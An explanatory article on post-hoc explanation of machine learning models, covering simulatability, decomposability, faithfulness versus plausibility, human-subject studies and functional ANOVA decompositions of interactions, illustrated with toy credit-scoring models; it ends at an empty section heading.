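# Post-hoc explanation of models too complex to simulate or decompose

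## What it means to explain a trained model

Post-hoc explanation is a group of machine learning techniques for describing what a trained model does. Analysts use them mostly on models that nobody can follow by reading, because the models combine many quantities and the effect of each depends on the others. Analysts can still change such a model's inputs, record how the outputs change, and describe the pattern. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these descriptions.

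A model here is a function, which Sarpong and Commey (2026) write as f(x) in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of one family of explanation methods. The input x is a list of values, and the output f(x) is a single number, such as a risk score. A model also has parameters, fixed numbers that determine how the inputs combine, such as the weights in a weighted sum. A person chooses the general form of the model, and a learning algorithm sets the parameters using past cases whose correct outputs are known. The trained model can then return an output for a new case. Some models have only a few parameters, but a neural network may need millions of multiplications for one prediction, as Molnar notes in *Methods Overview* (2025), a chapter of his textbook on interpretable machine learning.

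### Two credit scores

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants on two yes/no facts. Let x1 be 1 if the applicant has a short credit history, and let x2 be 1 if the applicant uses most of their available credit. Each is 0 otherwise. The score counts risk points, so a higher number is worse for the applicant. The product model computes 2·x1·x2, and the sum model computes x1 + x2.

| Short history (x1) | High credit use (x2) | Product model | Sum model |
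|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The two models agree on applicants with neither a short history nor high credit use, and on applicants with both. In the sum model, a short history adds one point to any applicant's score, while in the product model it adds two points if the applicant also has high credit use and none otherwise. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable on the output depends on the values of others. The order of an interaction is the number of variables involved, so the product model has an interaction of order two. The sum model has no interactions because it is additive, meaning that it sums a separate function of each variable.

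A local explanation covers one prediction, such as why an applicant got two points, while a global explanation covers the model as a whole, such as how a short history affects scores in general. Molnar recommends local methods for odd cases. For example, an engineer might take the prediction with the largest error and check whether the case was hard, the recorded answer was wrong or the model was poor. Global methods mostly produce averages over a dataset, which are useful for debugging and for giving outsiders a broad idea of which inputs matter.

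Interactions make it risky to apply a local explanation of one case to another. Under the product model, removing the short history lowers the score by two for an applicant with both facts, but changes nothing for an applicant with a short history and low credit use. A correct explanation of the first score is therefore wrong about the second. The sum model doesn't have this problem because each fact adds one point in every case. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) gives the same warning about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an image classifier's output, because changing one pixel may produce a very different map.

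### How a model works, and what else it can tell

Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, sorts the field's techniques by the question they address. Transparency addresses "how does the model work?" and can apply to the whole model (simulatability), its separate parts (decomposability) or the training procedure (algorithmic transparency). Post-hoc explanation addresses "what else can the model tell me?" and includes explanations in words, visualizations, local explanations and explanations by example.

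A post-hoc explanation can be useful without showing how a model computed its output. For example, a diagnostic system might show a doctor the past tumours most similar to the present one. Lipton points out that people explain themselves in much the same way. They give reasons for their decisions, but nobody can observe how the brain reached those decisions, and a separate process may produce the reasons. Post-hoc explanation also has a practical advantage, because it leaves the model unchanged and so doesn't reduce its predictive performance.

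In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) make a similar distinction based on the stage of work. An analyst can restrict a model's form before training so that people can understand the result, or train whichever model predicts best and extract information from it afterwards. They recommend the first approach when the underlying relationship is fairly simple, and the second when it is so complex that only an intricate model predicts acceptably.

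Lipton adds that his division is not absolute, because post-hoc techniques also try to uncover what particular parameters do, an aim he classes under transparency. Molnar reaches the same view by considering logistic regression, a standard model for yes/no outcomes. It usually counts as readable, but after training, analysts have to convert its coefficients into odds ratios before they can interpret them.

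For each of the two credit scores, both approaches show exactly how the score depends on the facts. Someone can read the formula, or ignore it and tabulate the scores of the four possible applicants. But with thirty yes/no facts, the table would need more than a billion rows, so an analyst who cannot read the formula has to sample, average or approximate, and the resulting explanation leaves out some of the model's behaviour.

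Filling in the table is a model-agnostic method because it uses only inputs and outputs and would work on any model. Molnar describes a common recipe for such methods, in which the analyst samples some data, alters it, collects the model's predictions on the altered data, and aggregates them. To measure the importance of credit history, for instance, an analyst can shuffle that column among the applicants and see how much the model's error grows. Model-specific methods use the internals of one type of model. For example, an analyst of a neural network might look for the images to which a single unit responds most strongly, which can't be done for a model that has no units.

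### Why people ask for explanations

Accuracy on cases held back from training measures the success of every supervised model. Lipton infers that people who also want an explanation care about something this accuracy does not measure.

An explanation can give people the chance to contest a decision. In the United States, a creditor who refuses a loan must state the principal reasons. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, trace this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. They find that it was meant to reduce discrimination and to let applicants see where they fell short and correct mistakes in their records. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, says in its official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the stated reasons must "accurately describe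 the factors actually considered or scored", though the creditor need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The bureau issued guidance in 2022 that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, then withdrew the guidance in 2025. According to Shanklin and colleagues, the duty itself survived both that withdrawal and a 2026 revision of the regulation.

A notice can meet this standard without telling the applicant whether fixing one problem is enough. Suppose the lender refuses anyone with one point or more. An applicant with both facts is refused under either model, and the lender can truthfully send the same notice, listing length of credit history and use of available credit. The applicant needs to fix only one of the two under the product model, but must fix both under the sum model, because fixing one still leaves a point.

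Shanklin and colleagues construct a larger example of the same kind. A short history and high credit use together add 4 to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing reasons that would split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and inquiries. But correcting the credit-use entry alone would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If that entry were a clerical error, the notice would not prompt the applicant to check it. Shanklin and colleagues do not claim that notices should always choose reasons by the effect of a single correction. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so that rule would credit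 neither.

Developers and their customers also want explanations to find errors. Lipton retells a case from a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues, who examined a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. The model rated patients with asthma as being at lower risk than others, which matched the records because those patients had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept asthma patients alive. Testing on further records from the same source could not have exposed the problem, since the pattern held there too. In *Goals of Interpretability*, Molnar calls models that rely on shortcuts of this general sort "Clever Hans predictors".

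Scientists also hope to use explanations to learn about the world from a model that predicts it well. Murdoch and colleagues mention work on how cells in the visual system relate to what an animal sees, and on interactions among genes in fruit flies. This is the most demanding use of explanations. A model trained to predict learns associations, and Lipton advises treating what it yields as hypotheses for experiment. Sarpong and Commey warn that most methods for scoring the importance of inputs can't identify causal effects without assumptions that researchers rarely state. Several models can also predict about equally well but have quite different interpretations, which Molnar calls the Rashomon effect, so even a perfect explanation of one model would not show which of them resembles the world.

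### Accuracy, faithfulness and persuasion

People who call an explanation good may mean that the model is right, that the explanation is right about the model, or that they find the explanation convincing. Murdoch and colleagues call the first predictive accuracy, which is how well the model fits the relationships in the data, and the second descriptive accuracy, which is how well an interpretation captures what the model learned. Descriptive accuracy is more commonly called faithfulness. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people.

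An example from the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* shows that a model's accuracy, the faithfulness of an explanation and the reassurance it gives are separate things. An image classifier trains on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs, and it learns to label anything orange as a basketball. It scores very well on new pictures of the same kind. A faithful explanation of its output would be "the object is orange", which would worry readers. An explanation that mentioned a round shape and black seams would reassure them but would be false.

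An explanation can also be unfaithful in ways that are harder to notice. "Each fact adds one point" is exactly true of the sum model. For the product model, it gives the right score for applicants with both facts or neither, and the wrong score for everyone else. An auditor who checked it only against refused applicants with two points would miss the error. Checking an explanation against the model also doesn't show whether people with short histories and high credit use really default more often, which requires repayment records.

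Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to conflate faithfulness and plausibility. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual grounds. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may then be the worst possible outcome. Even if users perform better with explanations than without, this doesn't show that the explanations are faithful. In another hypothetical case, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the output.

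They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. That seems right for large models, but it is too strong for small ones. Anybody can check "each fact adds one point" against the table above, and researchers can likewise try an explanation method on a model whose workings they already know.

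Language models have made the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations more pressing because they produce fluent reasons so easily. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argued that training methods favour plausible self-explanations over faithful ones, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

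Part of the difficulty is that researchers define a faithful explanation differently. Jacovi and Goldberg ask it to reflect the model's true reasoning process, while Shanklin and colleagues ask it to represent the model's behaviour on a particular input. An explanation can meet the second definition without meeting the first. For example, a rule that assigns two points when both facts hold, and none otherwise, returns the same four scores as the product model without multiplying anything. One explanation can be faithful to both the rule and the product model under the behavioural definition, but perhaps not under the stricter one.

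Whichever definition researchers choose, an explanation simpler than the model will seldom be completely faithful, because simplifying discards something. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want a graded standard, under which a method could be faithful enough for some tasks or some regions of the input space. By that standard, "each fact adds one point" explains the product model poorly for a lender whose applicants mostly have only one of the two facts, but it would almost never give a wrong score for a lender whose applicants nearly all have both or neither.

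## Simulatability, or working through a model by hand

A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, do every calculation needed to reach the output. Lipton considers this the strictest sense of transparency, because the person can contemplate the entire model at once. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, specify that the person must do this without a computer. Without a condition like this, every model that runs would qualify. Their example is a defence lawyer who wants to verify that a client's risk score is correct.

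The product model takes two multiplications and the sum model takes one addition, so they are about equally easy to simulate. A single interaction therefore does not make a model too hard to work through by hand. But the number of possible interactions grows very quickly with the number of variables. Thirty yes/no variables form 435 pairs and more than a billion groups of any size. If a score gave separate points to every group, a person reading one entry per second would need 34 years to read them all.

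### The size of a model and the length of one prediction

Lipton points out that the size of some models grows much faster than the time they take to make a prediction. He therefore suggests two subtypes of simulatability, one based on the model's total size and the other on the computation needed for one prediction.

A decision tree shows the difference between working out one prediction and reading the whole model. It is a flow chart of tests, such as whether an applicant's credit history is shorter than two years. Each answer leads to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. In a balanced tree of depth 20, every path passes through 20 tests. The number of branches doubles at each level, so the tree has 2^20 = 1,048,576 leaves and 1,048,575 tests. At one second per test, a person can work out a prediction in 20 seconds, but would need about 12 days of nonstop reading to go through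 the whole tree once.

Whether this tree is simulatable depends on what the person wants to find out. The lawyer can check the client's score with 20 tests. An auditor who wants to know whether the tree ever refuses an applicant with a spotless record may have to follow many routes, because following one route reveals almost nothing about the others.

The score with a billion entries also takes far more steps to work out for some applicants than for others. If an applicant has only five of the thirty facts, the only groups that count are those made up entirely of these five, so the score is a sum of 31 numbers. For an applicant with all thirty facts, it is a sum of more than a billion.

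### Why no family of models is simulatable as such

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results, with no interactions between inputs. It is often cited as the standard example of a readable model. With 10,000 weights, one prediction takes 10,000 multiplications and about as many additions. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, allow two seconds per mental calculation in their model of how people reason, and at that rate the prediction takes about eleven hours. A person who gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right has about one chance in 500 million of finishing without an error, although many errors would be too small to change a yes/no answer. A prediction takes far fewer steps if most inputs are zero. For instance, if the inputs record which words appear in a message, a message with thirty different words needs only thirty of the weights.

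A rule list is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies gives the output. Working through a list of 5,000 rules by hand can take anywhere from one check, if the first rule applies, to 5,000, if none of them do.

A small neural network is easy to work through by hand, even though neural networks have a reputation for being hard to simulate. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and, in a common design, replaces a negative result with zero. A network with one neuron can reproduce the product model by adding x1 and x2, subtracting 1, replacing a negative result with zero, and doubling what remains. A network with two inputs and three such neurons needs nine multiplications, nine additions and four comparisons to reach a yes/no answer.

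Lipton concludes that linear models, rule-based systems and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, since large ones may be less transparent than a compact neural network. He admits that a "reasonable time" for working through a model by hand is subjective, but thinks the limits of human cognition keep the ambiguity to several orders of magnitude. People might disagree about whether an hour is reasonable, but they would hardly disagree that 34 years is too long.

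Researchers still label whole families of models as simulatable or decomposable. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compares sixteen methods and lists decision trees as simulatable and linear models as decomposable. It also uses tree size and the number of non-zero weights as proxies for interpretability. These proxies fit Lipton's view better than the labels do, because a tree of depth 3 that fits on a page gets the same label as a tree of depth 20 that does not.

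### Experiments with people

Slack and colleagues tested how well people can run models by hand. They recruited 1,000 participants through Prolific, a site for paid studies, and had each of them run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, with two, three or five inputs. They had also planned a version with ten inputs, but dropped it after seeing how long pilot participants took. Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet that listed the multiplications and additions, and they could use Google's search bar to calculate the last formula. They then had to give the model's answer after a small change to one input. They could see their earlier working but had no blank worksheet to redo it.

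The answers were yes or no, in equal numbers, so guessing would be right half the time. These are the results for the 930 participants who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried fully:

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

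Participants did better than guessing on the original input for all three models, and Slack and colleagues count this as strong support for the simulatability of all three. Beating chance is an easy standard to meet. If every participant either worked out the answer or tossed a coin, a score of 60% would mean that only about one in five worked it out, and the tree's score would mean that just over half did. After the input was changed, the result for the network was not distinguishable from guessing.

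Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed to run each model on a given input. In their example, a route through five levels of a tree takes 17 operations and a route through ten takes 32. Participants took longer as the count rose, and some spent more than 30 minutes on a network. Their accuracy fell clearly with the count only for trees. Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, which led the researchers to suggest that people struggle above about 100 operations. But they tested no tree or regression of that length, so they could not tell whether the cause was the number of operations or something particular to networks. The size of the network is also unclear, because the text describes one layer of three neurons and the printed worksheet has two layers.

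People do even worse without a worksheet. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, about a fifth of whom worked without a model. The rest were given a model that used either two variables (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. The researchers built the two models to give the same rounded prediction for nearly every apartment. Participants practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve new ones, they guessed the model's prediction, saw the actual prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

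Participants who saw the coefficients of the two-variable model made the best guesses about its predictions, as the researchers had expected. Those who saw all eight coefficients made the worst, worse even than participants who saw none. Both results held in a second experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the eight-coefficient result, but chance is an unlikely explanation because the result appeared in both experiments. An eight-variable linear model needs only eight multiplications and eight additions, far fewer than 100 operations, so you can't tell from the number of operations alone whether people will manage a model in practice.

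A person can do well at this kind of test, which researchers call forward simulation, without simulating the model in Lipton's sense. The participants who could not see the coefficients had no way to work through the model's calculations, but they had seen its predictions for ten apartments and could guess from those. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants likewise had no parameters to calculate from, and predicted how a simulated AI would classify a time series by looking at a heatmap of the relevant moments. Failure is more informative, because someone who can see the model and still cannot predict its output has not managed to work through it.

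### Whether seeing the model helps people notice its mistakes

One reason to want a simulatable model is to catch its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this with an invented apartment that had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The models added $350,000 for each bathroom without adjusting for the unusual combination, so their predictions were far too high. In the first two experiments, participants who saw the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those who did not, and their estimates were worse as a result. On ordinary apartments, participants followed the visible two-variable model no more closely than the hidden eight-variable model, although following either one exactly would have given them better estimates on average.

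In the third experiment, 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they saw any model. Seeing the coefficients then made no significant difference to how well people corrected the mistakes. The researchers suspected that the coefficients had distracted people from the apartment itself, or that people had stuck too closely to their own earlier guess of the model's prediction. In the fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, they dropped the guessing step and used only the two-variable model. People who saw the coefficients again corrected the mistakes less. When people saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms, they corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients made essentially no difference.

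This suggests that the earlier guess was not the whole cause, because people no longer had a guess to stick to. It supports distraction as an explanation but doesn't establish it. The coefficients may instead have made a high price look justified, and the warning may have made people doubt the calculation. If distraction is the cause, two coefficients are enough to distract people.

The same coefficients did help the researchers, who saw that the model put an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms and used this to design the apartment it got wrong. They note that this would have been much harder with a hidden model. A visible model may therefore be more useful to someone looking for its weak points than to someone working quickly through many cases. The experiments tested only the quick casework, with laypeople and a single kind of model.

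### Time, memory, training and aids

Working from memory lowers accuracy more for some models than for others. Bin Rawshan and colleagues had 340 people predict the output of a small neural network on mushrooms or wines described by six attributes. Participants used a simpler model fitted to imitate the network, rather than the network itself. This was either a decision tree with two or three levels or a linear model with three or six weights, and it agreed with the network in 90% of the cases shown. With the tree in view, people were right 79% of the time on mushrooms and 75% on wines, but from memory they were right 64% of the time on both. People who had learned the weights did about as well from memory as with the weights in view, but on mushrooms they were right only 66% of the time even with the weights visible.

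Interviews with 24 students in an earlier stage of the work help explain this. To recall a tree, the students had to remember each test, its threshold and the test that came next, and one wrong threshold could send them down the wrong branch. Some students who were given weights did rough multiplication, while others ignored the numbers and remembered only which attributes counted for or against an answer. This shortcut still works well when someone forgets details, but it only approximates the model's calculation.

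These averages also depend on the participants' skill. The study by Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed its comprehension questions, so its results describe roughly the better half of those who tried. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) compared several tasks and found that predicting a model's output needed the most mental arithmetic. Even without time pressure, only the top performers benefited as expected from short, faithful explanations. An accountant who used the same model every day might do far better than any of these groups, but none of these studies trained people for weeks on one model.

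Aids can extend the limit a long way. A pocket calculator makes the eight-variable apartment model easy, and a worksheet lets people run a network they could not hold in their heads. How a model is written out also matters. *Agentic-imodels* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, GPT-4o, in place of human participants. GPT-4o read a printed description of a fitted model and answered questions about its behaviour. It passed 69% of the tests for ordinary linear regression, but only 17% for TabPFN, a neural network that predicted best among the sixteen established methods compared. Given the full equation of one linear model, it could calculate outputs from inputs but failed to find the input that would give a stated output.

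Singh and colleagues then had coding agents design new models to predict well and score highly on such tests. One model passed 71% of the tests and predicted almost as accurately as TabPFN. The scores depend on the printout as well as the model, because some printouts give every coefficient and others may only rank the inputs by importance. They also depend on the reader, so a newer language model might pass more of the tests. A person who has a language model read the printout may get the right output, but hasn't worked through the calculation and would still need a way to check the answer.

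## Decomposability, and how interactions between variables defeat it

A person who cannot work through a whole model may still understand it piece by piece. Lipton calls a model decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A test in a decision tree might correspond to a plain description, such as all patients whose blood pressure is above some level, and a weight in a linear model might represent how strongly an input is associated with the outcome. A linear model with 10,000 weights takes hours to run by hand, but a person can see how it treats one input by looking up a single weight.

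Because the definition covers inputs as well as parameters, it excludes some linear models. If an input is an anonymous code or the product of elaborate preprocessing, a reader can learn very little from its weight. Lipton also warns that weights can look intuitive and still be fragile. In his example, flu vaccination may be associated with higher or lower flu risk depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

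Some invented figures show how the sign can change. Suppose vaccination lowers everyone's risk of flu by 5 percentage points, from 20% to 15% for frail people and from 6% to 1% for others. Suppose also that 80% of vaccinated people are frail, compared with 10% of unvaccinated people. Then 12.2% of vaccinated people and 7.4% of unvaccinated people catch flu. A linear model with vaccination as its only input gives it a weight of +4.8 points. Adding frailty as an input changes the weight to −5 points. Both weights are correct, but each describes vaccination relative to the other inputs in its model. The vaccine helps both groups equally, so the example contains no interaction. The parts of a model can therefore mislead readers even when the model is purely additive.

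### What an interaction does to the parts

In the sum model, the weight of 1 on a short credit history fully describes its effect. No single number can do this in the product model, because the effect of a short history there depends on credit use.

*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) uses a formal definition of interaction by the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu. Two inputs interact if the rate at which the output changes with one depends on the other (that is, if the mixed second derivative is nonzero somewhere). For yes/no inputs, the equivalent is a difference of differences. In the product model, a short history adds 2 points for applicants with high credit use and 0 for the rest, so the difference is 2. In the sum model, it adds 1 point for both groups, so the difference is 0. When an input interacts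 with no other, the model splits exactly into a function of that input plus a function of all the rest, so a reader can study the input by itself.

A model with one interaction can still be readable, because a reader can treat the interacting pair as a single part, as in "two points for both facts together". Herbinger and colleagues show a model of bicycle rentals in which the hour of the day has a different effect on working days than on other days. A reader needs two curves for the hour instead of one, which adds little work. Interactions make a model hard to read when there are many of them or when each involves many variables.

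### Every function is a sum of terms

Any function of several variables can take the form of a sum with one term for each group of variables. For three variables it is

f(x1, x2, x3) = c + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + f3(x3) + f12(x1, x2) + f13(x1, x3) + f23(x2, x3) + f123(x1, x2, x3).

Here c is a constant, f1 depends only on x1, f12 depends only on x1 and x2, and so on. Such a sum always exists, because the last term can be the entire function and the others can be zero.

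An additive model keeps only the terms for small groups of variables. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) call a model additive of order n if no term involves more than n variables. At order one, the model is a sum of curves, one for each variable, and a reader can look at each curve separately. At order two, it may also contain surfaces, one for each pair of variables. The best-known example of order two is the explainable boosting machine, which builds its curves and surfaces from many shallow decision trees. If n equals the number of variables, every function is additive of order n.

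Cheon, Joo and Lee (2026), in *Gradient Boosting with Kolmogorov–Arnold Units for Interpretable Regression beyond Pairwise Interactions*, trained a model on 21,613 house sales around Seattle and split it into terms. Raising a house's building grade from 7 to 11 adds $360,000 to the predicted price, which a reader can get from one curve. Enlarging the above-ground living area from 1,500 to 4,000 square feet adds $300,000 in the north of the county and $268,000 in the south, so the reader also needs the surface for area and latitude.

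With 20 variables, the number of possible terms is as follows:

| Variables in the term | Number of terms |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 190 |
| 3 | 1,140 |
| 4 | 4,845 |
| 5 to 20 | 1,042,380 |
| Total | 1,048,575 |

A reader could get through the 210 curves and surfaces, but not the whole list. Each term beyond order two is also harder to understand, because a function of three variables doesn't fit in one surface plot. Machine learning models often have hundreds or thousands of variables rather than 20, as Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026) note in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*. With 1,000 variables there are 499,500 pairs, and *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) describes the number of terms as potentially prohibitive even when the sum stops at pairs.

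Analysts turn to statistical summaries mainly because there are so many terms. These summaries average over the terms, keep only the largest, or combine them into one number per variable.

The count is an upper limit, though, and a model's structure can keep the actual number of terms far below it. Hiabu, Meyer and Wright (2023), in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition*, give the example of a model that adds two small trees, one testing inputs 1 and 2 and the other testing inputs 3, 4 and 5. No term can mix inputs from different trees, so an analyst has at most 10 terms to work out instead of 31. If every tree in such a sum makes only one test, the model has no interactions. The reduction shrinks as the trees get deeper, since a tree that tests all 20 variables along one path can contain terms of any order.

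### Splitting the variance among the terms

Functional ANOVA measures how much each term matters by dividing the variance of a model's output among the terms. (ANOVA is short for analysis of variance, but this is not the familiar test for differences between group means.) The constant is the average output. The term for one variable is the average output at each value of that variable, minus the constant. The term for a pair is the average output at each combination of the two variables' values, minus the constant and both single-variable terms. Terms for larger groups follow the same pattern.

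If the two facts in the product model are independent and each holds for half of the applicants, one applicant in four scores 2 and the others score 0, so the constant is 0.5. Applicants with a short history score 1 on average and the rest score 0, so the short-history term is +0.5 for the first group and −0.5 for the second. The credit-use term takes the same values by symmetry. The interaction term is the score minus the constant and these two terms.

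| Short history | High credit use | Constant | History term | Credit-use term | Interaction term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2 |

A term that is +0.5 half the time and −0.5 otherwise has a variance of 0.25. The score has a variance of 0.75, and the three terms contribute 0.25 each, so each term's variance share, or Sobol' index, is one third.

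For the sum model, the constant is 1, the single-variable terms are again +0.5 or −0.5, and the interaction term is zero for everyone. The total variance is 0.5, and each variable accounts for half of it. A model that gave two points to anyone with at least one of the facts would have the same single-variable terms as these two models. An analyst who looked only at the effect of each variable could not tell the three scores apart, although they treat an applicant who corrects one problem quite differently.

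If the analyst drops the interaction term from the product model, the remaining terms give −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 for the four applicants. No additive formula has a lower average squared error, and this one accounts for two thirds of the variance, but it is wrong by half a point for every applicant.

The shares also depend on who applies. If the two facts remain independent and each holds for only 10% of applicants, the interaction accounts for 82% of the product model's variance. If each holds for 90%, it accounts for 5%. The formula 2·x1·x2 is the same in both populations, and an applicant with both facts can still remove both points by correcting either one. A small share therefore shows only that an additive approximation does well on average in a particular population, not that the model is nearly additive.

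### Why the split is not unique

Different sets of terms can produce the same model scores. One can write the product model as 2·x1·x2, with no single-variable terms, or as one point for each fact that holds, minus one point if exactly one holds. Both formulas return the four scores in the table above, but the effect of a short history on its own is zero in the first and one point in the second. Hiabu and colleagues conclude that discussing which terms are zero means little until people agree on a rule for choosing among such formulas.

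With independent inputs, functional ANOVA requires every term to average to zero over each of its variables, and only one set of terms satisfies this. This rule moves as much as possible into the terms for small groups of variables. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that converts any other version to this one, for models built from trees. On the product model, it starts from an interaction table containing 0, 0, 0 and 2. The row for applicants with a short history averages 1, so the algorithm subtracts 1 from that row and adds it to the short-history term. The columns now average −0.5 and +0.5, and the algorithm moves these amounts to the credit-use term. Finally, it moves the short-history term's own average of 0.5 to the constant. The result is the table above, and no step changes any score.

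Skipping this procedure can lead to absurd readings of real models. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on Californian house prices. When they plotted the interaction between latitude and longitude before applying the procedure, the most expensive real estate appeared to lie in the Pacific Ocean. After the algorithm moved the single-variable effects out of the interaction, the plot showed the influence of Los Angeles and San Francisco. They also applied the algorithm to models that imitated COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and found that the strength of the single-variable effects varied considerably with the data distribution they assumed.

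Changing the scale of the output can also create or remove an interaction. If x1 and x2 are positive numbers, x1·x2 contains an interaction, but its logarithm, log x1 + log x2, does not. Logistic regression, which lenders often use for credit scoring, adds up the effects of the inputs on the log-odds scale and then converts the total into a probability. This conversion creates interactions, because the effect of one input on the probability depends on the values of the others. An input that adds 1 to the log-odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%.

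### What correlated variables do

The calculations so far assumed that the two facts are independent, which is unlikely for real applicants. Suppose that 40% of applicants have both a short history and high credit use, 40% have neither, and 10% have each fact alone. Under the sum model, applicants with a short history now score 1.8 on average and the others score 0.2, because a short history usually comes with high credit use. Terms computed from these averages are +0.8 or −0.8 for each variable. Together they overshoot, and the interaction term corrects this with −0.6 for applicants with both facts and +0.6 for those with neither. This interaction comes from the correlation between the facts, since the model only adds them. Bordt and von Luxburg derive the same result for normally distributed inputs, where the false interaction grows in proportion to the correlation.

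One remedy is to break the correlation by holding a short history fixed and averaging over the credit use of all applicants, whatever their history. This recovers x1 + x2 exactly, with no interaction. But it also runs the model on combinations that seldom or never occur, where its outputs may be arbitrary. Hiabu and colleagues point out that, as a result, two models can agree wherever there are data and still get different explanations.

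In 2007, the statistician Giles Hooker proposed another remedy, relaxing the conditions on the terms so that they give a unique answer for dependent inputs as well. Applied to the sum model, his version correctly finds no interaction, but the two variables' shares of the variance no longer add up to one. The score has a variance of 0.8, of which each fact contributes 0.25. The remaining 0.3 arises because the two facts tend to occur together, so it belongs to neither variable alone.

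No remedy works if the dependence is complete. If every applicant has either both facts or neither, the product model and the sum model agree on every applicant's score, and the data cannot show whether the facts interact. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that a decomposition exists under mild conditions that exclude perfect dependence, and derives it for functions of two yes/no inputs.

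### How much interaction trained models contain

A trained model could have a million terms, but most of them might be negligible. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this by measuring the average order of the terms in several classifiers, weighting each term by its typical size. Excluding the constant, the sum model would score 1 and the product model 4/3.

The study compared an additive model without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest (which averages many deep trees) and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives a new case the majority label of the most similar past cases. The four data sets covered income, commuting time, credit risk and iris flowers. Each had at most ten inputs, few enough to estimate every term.

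The amount of interaction varied widely between classifiers. The additive model was fairly accurate throughout, and on the harder data sets some model with interactions usually did slightly better. The nearest-neighbour classifier used very high-order interactions and tended to be less accurate than the additive model. Bordt and von Luxburg conclude that competitive accuracy seems to require some interaction, but that some classifiers contain more than they need. The comparison is small, and they call it a simple investigation, but it does show that high-order terms in a model are poor evidence that the task requires them.

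The nearest-neighbour classifier is also an example of a model that is hard to decompose but easy to explain. The procedure is easy to understand, and an analyst can explain a prediction by listing the past cases that determined it. Likewise, a model that returns 1 if an odd number of 20 facts hold, and 0 otherwise, takes one sentence to describe. If the facts are independent and each is as likely to hold as not, the model decomposes into a constant and a single term involving all 20 variables, so every plot of the effect of one or two variables would be flat.

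High-order terms are also hard to measure. Bordt and von Luxburg tried to recover the terms of checkerboard functions, whose output depends on several inputs jointly but not on any smaller group of them. With enough samples, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely. They could reliably detect a seven-way interaction, but estimating it precisely would have taken impractically many samples. With too few samples, false lower-order terms appeared. Some interactions that analysts find in a model may therefore be artifacts of the estimation.

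### The case that low orders are enough

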